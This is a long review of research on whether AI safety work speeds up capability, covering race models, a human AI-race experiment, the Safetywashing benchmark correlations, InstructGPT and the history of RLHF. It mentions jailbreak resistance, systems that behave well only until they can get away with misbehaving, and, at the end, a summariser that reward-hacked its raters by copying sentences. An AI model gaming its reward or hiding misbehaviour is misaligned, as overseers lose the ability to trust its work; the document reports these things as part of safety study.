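*B* and *A* describe how productive the firm is at each kind of work, and β and α describe how quickly the results grow with computing power. The key number is θ. If it is positive, better performance makes a given level of safety harder to reach, and a larger θ means a heavier "safety tax", the performance given up to build a safe system. If it is negative, better performance makes safety easier to reach. The authors suggest that this might happen where customers reject unsafe products, as they probably would with self-driving cars.

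The firms then compete for a prize. A firm's chance of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of all firms. The safety level *s* is the odds that a firm avoids causing a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. In the basic version every firm can independently cause a disaster that wipes out the prize and costs each firm *d*. With *q* for a firm's chance of winning and σ for the chance that nobody causes a disaster, each firm maximises

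σ*q* − (1 − σ)*d* − *r*(*X*ₛ + *X*ₚ).

In another version only the winner can cause a disaster.

Jensen and colleagues use this model to study the price of computing power, but it also gives a test for research with side effects. Putting the first equation into the second gives

*s* = (*A*/*B*^θ) *X*ₛ^α *X*ₚ^(−θβ).

Now suppose a research result multiplies safety productivity *A* by *a* and performance productivity *B* by *b*, while the firm spends exactly as before. Safety is then multiplied by *a*/*b*^θ, so it rises only if

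*a* > *b*^θ.

A method that improves safety productivity by 10% and performance productivity by 5% has *a* = 1.10 and *b* = 1.05. If θ = 1, safety is multiplied by 1.10/1.05, a rise of about 5%. If θ = 3, it is multiplied by 1.10/1.158, a fall of about 5%. The break-even value of θ is about 1.95. For a firm that starts with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the risk falls to about 9.6% if θ = 1 and rises to about 10.5% if θ = 3. The method improves safety productivity twice as much as performance productivity in both cases, so judging whether the result is good requires an estimate of θ as well as the ratio between the two gains.

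However, firms would change their spending. If two identical firms both adopt the method, their performance rises equally, so neither gains on the other, and the method has the same effect as multiplying *A* by *a*/*b*^θ. Once systems are fairly safe, extra safety benefits a firm less, and the best level of safety spending falls roughly in proportion to 1/*s*. In the new equilibrium with α = 0.5, the 5% rise shrinks to about 3%, and the 5% fall shrinks to a little over 3%. The condition still holds in this symmetric case. It can fail when only one firm has the method, because that also changes who is likely to win.

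A side effect can also bring in money, which buys computing power. If a firm multiplies both kinds of spending by *c*, its safety is multiplied by *c*^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5 and θ = 1, the extra money doesn't change the firm's safety. With θ = 3, doubling the firm's computing power halves the odds of avoiding a disaster unless the firm also shifts more of it to safety. Jensen and colleagues likewise found that, in equilibrium among identical firms, more expensive computing power makes the outcome safer exactly when θ is greater than α/β.

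Nobody has a good estimate of θ for the systems that people worry about most. The paper cites evidence that models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improve similarly with size. This is mildly encouraging for today's chatbots, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to control a system much more capable than its overseers.

### Helping the more careful developer

A side effect that one company keeps to itself works differently, because it resembles a subsidy to that company. How such a subsidy affects the race is the theoretical question behind the claim that safety-focused developers should stay near the front.

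Jensen and colleagues found that a big enough subsidy to any single firm makes disaster almost impossible, because the firm gets so far ahead that it can spend its cheap computing power on safety. A smaller subsidy can lower safety, because the favoured firm still has to compete. The result depends on the prize being fixed. If a firm values better performance for its own sake, it may keep pushing for it even without rivals.

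They then gave firms different beliefs about how hard safety is to achieve. In one example, one firm correctly believes that *A* is 10, while the other thinks it is higher and therefore spends too little on safety. If the second firm is far too optimistic, helping the first is better than helping the second. If the second is only slightly too optimistic, helping the first can be worse, and often makes a disaster more likely than giving no subsidy. The favourable result also doesn't hold in general unless only the winner can cause a disaster, presumably because the over-optimistic firm otherwise remains dangerous even after it loses.

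The harm arises because the rival cuts corners to keep up when the careful firm pulls ahead, and the careful firm may not be able to make up for this with its own extra safety spending. Helping the less careful firm takes some pressure off it, and the careful firm won't sacrifice much safety to catch up. This was clearest when Jensen and colleagues measured caution by how much a firm would suffer from a disaster. In many of those cases, subsidising the firm that would suffer less was safer.

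These findings are patterns in numerical solutions of the model at many combinations of values, not theorems. The authors assume that every firm wants to win and cares about safety only because a disaster would spoil the prize, and they note that a developer who cared purely about safety would behave differently. Their work therefore supports keeping a safety-focused company ahead only if that company is much more careful than its closest rival. Judging how companies have actually behaved requires historical evidence.

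### The value of a month of delay

Neither model includes time, so neither can be used to weigh a better-placed leader against less time to prepare. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) does include time. It models three companies, or labs, during a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab gives a constant share of its computing power to capability research and 5% to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

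Danger comes from two sources. Having a system of a given capability in use is risky for as long as it is in use, which Gan calls state hazard. Training a stronger system is risky because nobody yet knows its properties, which he calls step hazard. Safety knowledge *S* builds up over time and reduces both. With *h* for the state hazard, *k* for the step hazard and *v* for the speed of capability progress, the monthly rate of catastrophe is

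λ = (*h* + *kv*) e^(−*S*).

An extra month of delay therefore has two effects. Labs reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but the world also spends longer exposed to systems at each level. Gan defines the value of a month as the fall in total hazard over the whole takeoff period from slowing research enough to delay arrival by a month. At the racing pace in his main scenario, the knowledge effect removes 10.8 percentage points of hazard and the exposure effect adds 2.6, so a month's delay lowers total hazard by about 8.3 points.

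The value can also be negative. Suppose step hazard is zero, *h* is the same at every level of capability, and safety knowledge grows at a constant rate *σ*. Over a takeoff period of *T* months, total hazard is

*H* = *h*(1 − e^(−*σT*))/*σ*.

This always grows with *T*. With an invented *h* of 2% a month and Gan's *σ* of 0.086, the chance of catastrophe is about 17% over 18 months and 21% over 69 months. Delay only adds exposure, because later systems are no more dangerous than early ones and so there is no reason to learn more before reaching them. The same is true in his main scenario if safety research produces no knowledge. A side effect that speeds up progress would then lower risk, and the people most pessimistic about safety research would have the least reason to want more time for it. Most worries about AI instead assume that later systems will be more dangerous and that people can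 learn something useful before they arrive.

### Why labs race anyway

Labs in this model don't always slow down when a month has a positive value. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's future profits, but each lab counts only its own expected losses from the danger it adds. Arriving earlier also brings profits sooner and improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. In the main scenario, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a given rival by 2.5.

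A lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if the month is worth at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

*N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the effect of a head start on the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. A common rule that set the same research share for all labs to maximise their joint profits would accept any month worth at least 0.25%, because labs that move together cannot gain on each other.

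| Case | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ to make that the equilibrium. The 18-month race is therefore an input, while the 69-month path is calculated from these inputs and amounts to nearly stopping capability research. When he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, a month at the racing pace is worth only 1.7 points, and the common rule lowers the risk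 to 3.8%. If the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes the assumed racing pace an equilibrium.

Restraint by one lab achieves much less than the common rule. If one lab cuts its research to the 0.06% that the rule would set, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what binding every lab would achieve. A safety researcher who withholds a useful method faces the same limit, because doing so slows the researcher's own lab while the others continue at nearly their old pace.

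Better safety research has a similar problem, even when it has no capability side effect, because labs respond by racing faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the pace stayed the same. But the labs raised their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk fell only to 66%. For the larger improvements he tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. Hendrycks and Mazeika's model B, which gains safety and no general capability, can therefore still bring powerful systems sooner.

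More competitors make things worse in Gan's main scenario, and a published side effect can create competitors by helping weaker companies catch up. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a related conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the industry towards speed and raises existential risk. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk changes sign at the same critical number. So an efficiency gain that reaches the whole industry could lower the risk in one market and raise it in another.

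### Sharing everything

Gan shows that publishing capability findings can slow a race if sharing is complete, contrary to the usual advice to keep them private. If every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately, they all work from the same frontier. No lab can get ahead, so speed no longer helps anyone win the prize. Each lab's research also raises the danger on their shared path, so each bears its full share of that danger along with the benefit of arriving sooner. The labs then choose the same total amount of research as under the common rule.

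A safety team that publishes one useful method is far from this ideal. The other labs gain the method while keeping their own discoveries secret, and they still compete for the prize. Delaying publication gives the first lab a head start. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out, can also read published findings. The result is weak support for publishing individual capability gains, but it does show that the harm comes partly from private advantage, which grows when one company keeps a side effect to itself.

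### Can companies hold back together?

The labs in Gan's model choose a pace once and keep to it, so they can't respond when a rival slows down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and watch each other. Safety advances at a constant speed *g*, between zero and the firms' top speed of 1. If the more capable firm's systems get ahead of safety, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that ends all profits. Each unit of a firm's capability raises its profits at a rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers them at a smaller rate β.

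A firm that races instead of keeping pace with safety gains 1 − *g* units of capability per unit of time. The authors summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, which they compare with two thresholds:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), both firms do better by racing together than by pacing together, and pacing can't last.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

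Between the two, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would prefer that both pace, but neither wants to slow down if it expects the other to keep racing, so the outcome depends on what they expect of each other.

Faster safety research favours pacing because it makes 1 − *g* smaller. With α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever capability is ahead of safety, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, so both outcomes are possible. If *g* rises to 0.6, the thresholds fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. The paper keeps the top speed fixed, but a capability side effect would raise it. If research raises both safety's speed and the top speed by 0.1, the difference between them stays at 0.5 and the thresholds stay at 0.5 and 1. With a constant hazard, safety research favours pacing only if it speeds up safety more than capability.

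This result is less clear-cut when the hazard grows with the gap between capability and safety. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing may then remain a possible equilibrium even if safety progresses almost as fast as the top speed. Secrecy also makes pacing harder. If firms see each other's systems only at release, a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts, and a longer delay makes this more tempting.

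That seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information was dangerous. The results differ because each team in the 2013 model chooses only once, and learning that a rival is close makes it reckless. When firms can keep adjusting, seeing a rival slow down gives them a reason to slow down too. The model with repeated adjustment seems closer to the situation of real companies, which release models several times a year and watch each other closely, though much of their work stays hidden until release.

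Trust matters even more in Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), in which a firm can't restart once it stops. If each firm thinks its rival is too likely never to stop, both race until disaster strikes. With perfect information and full trust, firms stop, but only when the proportional gain in profit from going further no longer exceeds the hazard. A method that makes every system 10% more profitable leaves that proportional gain unchanged, so firms stop at the same point. A method that lowers the hazard leads firms to go further before stopping.

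An invented example shows how far this can go. Let a firm's profit be proportional to 1 + *t* after *t* months of development, and let the monthly hazard of disaster be constant at λ. The proportional gain from another month is 1/(1 + *t*), so the firms stop at *t* = 1/λ − 1. With a hazard of 2%, they stop after 49 months and face a 62% chance of disaster. If safety research halves the hazard to 1%, they continue for 99 months and face a 63% chance. The research lets the firms continue development for longer at about the same overall risk. With other profit functions, the longer development would offset a smaller or larger share of the safety gain.

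### The White House Accord

A recent agreement allows a rough test of these models. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the US president. According to Gan, each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on the pace of development.

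Gan predicts that audits won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. But audits could lower risk by making labs put more effort into safety. To estimate how much, he raises every lab's safety share in his model from 5% to 25% of its computing power. The labs respond by putting the other 75% into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the chance would be 4%. He doesn't say how well the audits would work, because the model doesn't include them.

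Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss the accord, but their model leaves more room for voluntary restraint. If the hazard is high enough, firms that can see each other's progress may pace themselves without any penalty, because each knows the other will respond to a breach. According to Gan, the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so it may do little to reduce the secrecy that makes pacing harder. A fair test of the accord would compare how labs divided their computing power before and after it. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development in the same month, and other company leaders supported him, so those statements might explain a slowdown better than the accord would. If companies kept to such statements without a binding rule, that would count against Gan's view that a voluntary pledge on speed can't hold.

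### People in an AI race

All these models assume that a competitor under pressure takes more risk. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company developing a technology. The analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs.

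In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in each round, 2.4 units against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, while Safe paid 1 and 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. A player's risk of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner or tied player who suffered a setback lost everything earned in the task.

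The data didn't support the main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%. A separate test of each person's willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. The findings in the title come from analyses that the researchers planned only after seeing these results.

The clearest pattern was imitation. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often overall than players who were ahead, but this pattern is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one version of the analysis, where the effect was barely significant.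 In another version it wasn't significant. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

The rules of the game may also explain part of the effect. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe and collect the higher payment each round with little fear of a setback. A real company that falls behind in AI has no such protection if its own system causes a catastrophe. Unsafe choices also did not endanger the opponent, although shared danger is central to every race model described here.

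Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge several other limits. The races were short, and every group faced the same competition, so the experiment had no group without a rival for comparison. Each choice also depended on everything earlier in the game, so the statistics show associations, not causes. The participants, 44% of them from South Africa, were not company executives, who answer to investors and regulators and may have years to think.

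The experiment therefore gives modest support to one link in the argument, that people match a rival's risky choices. This bears on Jensen and colleagues' warning about helping a slightly more careful developer. If rivals copy the leader, a careful leader might make them more careful, provided they can see its caution. But if they respond mainly to being behind, the careful developer's lead could make them less careful. The experiment can't separate these two effects well enough to show which is larger.

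## Measurements of how much safety methods add to capability

In the race models, the size of a side effect is an assumption, but researchers can also try to measure it on real systems. They can compare many AI models to see whether the ones that do well on safety tests are simply the more capable ones, or they can test one model before and after applying a safety method. People often treat the first kind of result as if it were the second.

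### Comparing many models

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models. The title is the paper's term for presenting a capability gain as progress on safety. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the rule against general capability gains, contributed the idea for the study, so it isn't an independent check on that rule.

They began by giving each model a single capabilities score. They ran 27 base models (which have only learned to predict text) and 26 chat models (which have had further training for conversation) on 12 standard tests, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. The results form a matrix *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighting of the tests along which the models differ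 most. If *w* is that set of weights, the score of model *i* is

score*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* *wⱼ* *Bᵢⱼ*.

This single score accounts for 71% of the variation among the chat models and 78% among the base models. Among chat models, the score ranges from −7.6 for the smallest version of Qwen-1.5 to 4.9 for Mixtral 8x22B. Llama-3 8B scores 1.1, nearly the same as the older and much larger Llama-2 70B, so the score isn't just a measure of size.

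They then ran the models on safety tests, flipped the scale where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders, between the safety scores and the capabilities score. A value of 1 means the more capable of two models always does better on the safety test, and −1 means it always does worse. For comparison, scores on the mathematics parts of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82, and the capability tests correlate with each other at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 0.4 low.

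| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability, chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people or AI judges prefer the answers | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Knowledge of everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Hard questions used in oversight experiments | GPQA | 0.78 |
| | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Older kinds of adversarial text | ANLI | 0.82 |
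| Calibration | RMS calibration error | 0.20 |
| Social bias | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| | Jailbreaks written by another model | −0.43 |
| Decent behaviour in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not just agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

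A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. The calibration figure is a correlation with accuracy on one large knowledge test, not with the capabilities score.

About half of the tests track capability closely. Ren and colleagues estimated the training compute for 21 of the chat models, and it correlates with TruthfulQA scores at 0.83 and with QuALITY scores at 0.92. A developer can raise these scores just by using more compute. As models become more capable, they get better at avoiding misconceptions, but they also become more sycophantic and learn more about weapons, which makes them more useful to someone planning an attack. More capable chatbots score higher on most "safety" tests, but that alone doesn't make them safer overall.

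Small changes in a test can reverse its correlation with capability. The version of BBQ that supplies enough information to answer the question has a correlation of 0.77, while the ambiguous version has a correlation of −0.37. BBQ's creators included the first version only as a comparison, but Google DeepMind has reported it as a safety measure.

Calibration shows how this can happen. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. It splits into two parts:

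Brier score = E[(*a*(*c*) − *c*)²] + E[*a*(*c*)(1 − *a*(*c*))],

where *c* is the model's stated confidence and *a*(*c*) is how often it is right at that confidence. Only the first part is about calibration. The second shrinks as the model gets more accurate.

A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is always 100% confident and right 90% of the time is overconfident, but its Brier score is much better (lower), at 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Across language models, better Brier scores have a 0.96 correlation with accuracy. RMS calibration error, the square root of the first term alone, has the 0.20 correlation shown in the table. For vision models, the correlations are 0.99 for the Brier score and 0.15 for RMS calibration error.

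The individual figures are less precise than they look. With 26 models, the 95% confidence interval around the −0.31 for human-written jailbreaks runs from about −0.6 to +0.1, so there may be no relationship. The figures near 0.8 are more precise, with an interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.9. Eight of the 26 chat models are different sizes of Qwen-1.5, so the effective sample is smaller than 26. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier and have published weights, so the study doesn't cover the leading commercial systems of its own time or today's. The correlations can also change over time. Ren and colleagues think that ANLI may have measured something distinct from capability in earlier models and no longer does.

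### Why a correlation isn't a side effect

A correlation between capability and a safety test shows how safety scores tend to change as models become more capable. It doesn't show how capability changes when someone applies a safety method, which is the side effect this section is about.

Suppose that models typically gain *m* points on a safety test for each point of capability. A method raises the safety score by Δ*S* and the capability score by Δ*C*. The side effect is Δ*C*. The part of the safety gain that ordinary progress would not have produced is

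Δ*S* − *m*Δ*C*.

With invented numbers, let *m* = 2 and Δ*S* = 10. If Δ*C* is 1, the method has a small side effect and 8 of the 10 points are a real safety gain. If Δ*C* is 5, the capability gain accounts for all 10 points. The safety test and its correlation with capability are the same in both cases, so the correlation alone can't show how large a method's side effect is. A high correlation is still a reason to ask for Δ*C* before believing a safety claim. A low correlation doesn't rule out a side effect. Jailbreak resistance doesn't improve with scale, but a particular method for improving it might still make a model better or worse at everything else.

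Ren and colleagues' harshest verdict is on scalable oversight, or ways of supervising systems whose work people can't fully check. GPQA and QuALITY are sets of difficult questions that researchers use to test whether a supervisor who doesn't know the answer can get it from a model that does. Ren and colleagues instead measured how well models answer the questions unaided, which improves with capability. That is a good reason not to report a GPQA score as a safety result, but it is little evidence of whether an oversight method works or what it adds to capability.

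Ren and colleagues acknowledge that holding the model fixed would solve much of the problem, and that the Brier score may be a good way to compare calibration methods on a single model. But they object that researchers don't stick to such conventions. Early work on classifying corrupted images used measures that controlled for general accuracy, and later work dropped them. They would rather have tests on which scale can't improve scores, and they want researchers to report how strongly each new safety test correlates with capability.

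### Testing one model before and after

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-known case in which researchers applied a safety method to a model and compared the result with the original. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3 in three sizes, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the first model to give answers that the second one rated highly.

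InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 on most safety measures. On TruthfulQA, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. When asked to work only from a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when told to be respectful, but did not improve significantly on two tests of bias.

The method lowered the model's scores on several public tests of general capability, including two of reading comprehension, one of French-to-English translation, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced it by mixing in some of the original training, in which the model predicts ordinary text, without making the contractors like the answers any less. HellaSwag is also one of the 12 tests in Ren and colleagues' capabilities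 score. By that score, the first version probably had a slightly negative side effect, and the improved version almost none.

TruthfulQA scores rise reliably with capability across models. The version closest to the one Ouyang and colleagues used, which requires answers to be both truthful and informative, has a 0.73 correlation with capability among chat models. Yet InstructGPT did far better on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of the same design, with no gain on the general tests. In the notation above, Δ*S* was large and Δ*C* was about zero. The benchmark's correlation with capability was therefore not a good reason to dismiss the result.

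But capability side effects include gains in usefulness, and these were large. The contractors preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt with worked examples to help it follow instructions, so careful prompting could recover some of the difference. Much of the training's effect was to make the model's existing abilities easier to use. GPT-3 could already summarise code and answer questions about it, for instance, but needed more careful prompting.

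This kind of gain hardly shows up on the public tests. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two large collections of public language tasks. They compared these two models and InstructGPT with a model that had only imitated the contractors' examples. InstructGPT's answers won 73% of its comparisons, and the other two models' answers won 27% and 30%. The models trained on the field's standard tasks were worse at what OpenAI's customers wanted than a model trained on examples of those customers' requests.

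The size of the side effect depends on the measure. It was zero or slightly negative on benchmarks, but the improvement in preference ratings was larger than the one from a hundredfold increase in model size. The benchmark results are the relevant measure for a rule that tells researchers to avoid general capability gains, while the preference ratings probably matter more for racing and investment.

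InstructGPT's measured gain also depends on the baseline, which is raw GPT-3 for the 85% figure and a model already trained on the contractors' examples for the 73% figure. If OpenAI would have trained on those examples anyway, only the second comparison measures what RLHF added.

Further training can also damage a safety property. Ren and colleagues found that RMS calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. Chat training usually combines several methods, so the difference can't be attributed to RLHF alone. A developer who checked only whether users liked the answers would miss this increase in error.

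### Can robustness, honesty and interpretability avoid side effects?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview published in January 2023 that people treat AI capability and alignment as separate directions when they are "almost the same thing". Two commenters on the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* on LessWrong rejected his conclusion but disagreed with each other about what safety researchers should do.

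One researcher, who had done early work on learning from human feedback, said that the relevant question is how safe AI systems are once they reach a given level of capability. In his view, making them smarter sooner doesn't help, because today's weaker systems weren't going to kill anyone. But he also thought it would be a bad idea to avoid safety work that improves capability, and his main examples were robustness and RLHF. He argued that researchers would be giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays in adoption, and that the loss would far outweigh the gain.

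The second commenter replied that researchers don't have to make that choice, because a lot of safety work doesn't affect general accuracy. His examples were most adversarial robustness research, transparency (understanding what happens inside a model), trojan detection (finding hidden behaviour that a trigger activates), anomaly detection and the honesty research published so far. Like Hendrycks and Mazeika, he distinguished honesty and calibration from accuracy.

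The first commenter disputed the list. He argued that unreliability is a major obstacle to many uses of AI, so any method that makes real products more robust makes them more valuable. He said confident false statements were holding back deployment at companies like Google, so honesty has a large commercial effect. He also said interpretability research, by which he meant much the same thing as transparency, often has capability side effects well above zero, especially if it explains what models are doing.

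By this point the two commenters were using different definitions of capability. The second counted only general abilities such as prediction, reasoning, planning and efficiency, which help with almost any task, and not changes that make something more valuable. He accepted that even a pure safety gain could bring danger closer by making deployment more likely, but thought this effect was very small compared with direct work on capabilities. He added that this worry, if taken seriously, would also count against discussing AI risk at all, since that attracts attention and investment too. InstructGPT's benchmark scores were flat but its users were much happier, so it has almost no side effect by his definition and a very large one by the other.

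The correlations that Ren and colleagues published the following year partly support each commenter on robustness. Resistance to jailbreaks and to attacks computed from a model's own internals doesn't improve with scale. The correlations are −0.31 and −0.28 for two of the jailbreak sets and −0.42 for an attack on image classifiers. Robustness to naturally occurring difficult pictures, which is closer to what a product needs in ordinary use, does improve with scale, with a correlation of 0.98. The arguments for working on the two kinds of robustness are much the same, so neither commenter could have predicted this difference by reasoning alone. Calibration is clearly distinct from accuracy if researchers measure it properly. Honesty is harder to judge because TruthfulQA mostly measures accuracy, but the sycophancy results suggest that capability alone won't produce honesty.

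There are hardly any measurements of how much interpretability adds to capability. Ren and colleagues left out transparency, trojans and anomaly detection because those areas had no well-established tests. The second commenter said he couldn't name a leading model whose accuracy had improved because of interpretability research. Another participant expected that to change, and pointed to a paper on a new network design as an early sign. The first commenter thought that most clever ideas from safety researchers had contributed little to progress compared with spending more money on larger models. He guessed that 10% more people working directly on capabilities might speed up progress by only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and computing power is the main limit. He guessed that safety researchers would add less.

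They also disagreed about how to decide. The first commenter gave an example in which one project yields 1 unit of safety and no capability, and another yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capability. He would value each as

safety progress − *X* × acceleration,

where *X*, like *C* in Christiano's estimate, is the harm from a unit of acceleration measured in units of safety progress. The second project is better whenever *X* is below 9. The second commenter accepted that the balance between safety and capability is what ultimately matters, but thought people would estimate it badly, because they are competing with each other and have strong incentives to build more capable systems. He therefore preferred a simple working rule of keeping capability gains to a minimum. He added that if robustness research ever became the best way to improve general accuracy, capability researchers would pour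 into it, and safety researchers should then move to something else.

That last point is sound for a researcher choosing a topic, but his case for the working rule is weaker when the effect is easy to measure. A team that can test its model before and after applying the method can report Δ*C* instead of relying on judgement, though only after doing the work. The test doesn't measure *X*, which depends on how quickly rivals copy the method and how much investment follows, and neither commenter gave a figure for it.

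## The case of RLHF and ChatGPT

People have debated RLHF's effect on investment in more detail than that of any other safety method. Researchers who worried about misaligned AI developed RLHF, OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's success brought a surge of investment into the field. People disagree about how much of that investment would have happened without RLHF, and whether the safety research that RLHF made possible outweighed the harm from the extra investment.

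### Why safety researchers built it

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program gives an AI system a numerical reward and the system learns to earn more of it. For many tasks, nobody can write a suitable program. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a paper from OpenAI and DeepMind, gives the examples of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. A simple hand-written reward for such a task often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what the designer wanted. The paper links this problem to wider worries about AI systems whose objectives differ from people's values.

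They let people choose instead. A contractor watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. If it gives the clips total rewards *R*₁ and *R*₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

e^(*R*₁) / (e^(*R*₁) + e^(*R*₂)).

If two clips have equal total predicted reward, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 1 raises the leading clip's chance to about 73%. The system trained to maximise the predicted reward while contractors kept comparing new clips. People judged less than 1% of what the system did. It learned most of a set of Atari games and simulated robot tasks from between 15 minutes and five hours of feedback, and new tricks such as a backflip from about an hour.

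Christiano and colleagues cited research on learning from human rankings going back to 2011 and said their algorithm followed the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014. Their contribution was to make the approach work with modern neural networks, on much harder tasks, and with a practical amount of human feedback.

Paul Christiano, who later estimated the payback fraction, explained his motives in an early 2023 defence of this work. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it to take the actions they rated highly. He expected problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. But before 2017 most researchers he talked to dismissed the approach because human judgements cost too much. He wanted to remove that objection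 so that people would work on the deeper problems. Proposed solutions to those problems, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, also require a model to learn from expensive human judgements.

Language was the obvious next step, because people express complicated wishes in words. Christiano and a colleague tried a small prototype in mid-2017, but it wasn't promising enough to scale up. The following year, Geoffrey Irving, who wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate, built a larger team at OpenAI. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) reported the team's first results with GPT-2. After the model was trained on only 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred its story continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

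Summaries went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the text and skipped irrelevant openings. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. The raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones, though not to the article's first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the model was exploiting shortcuts the raters took. This is an early case of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend.

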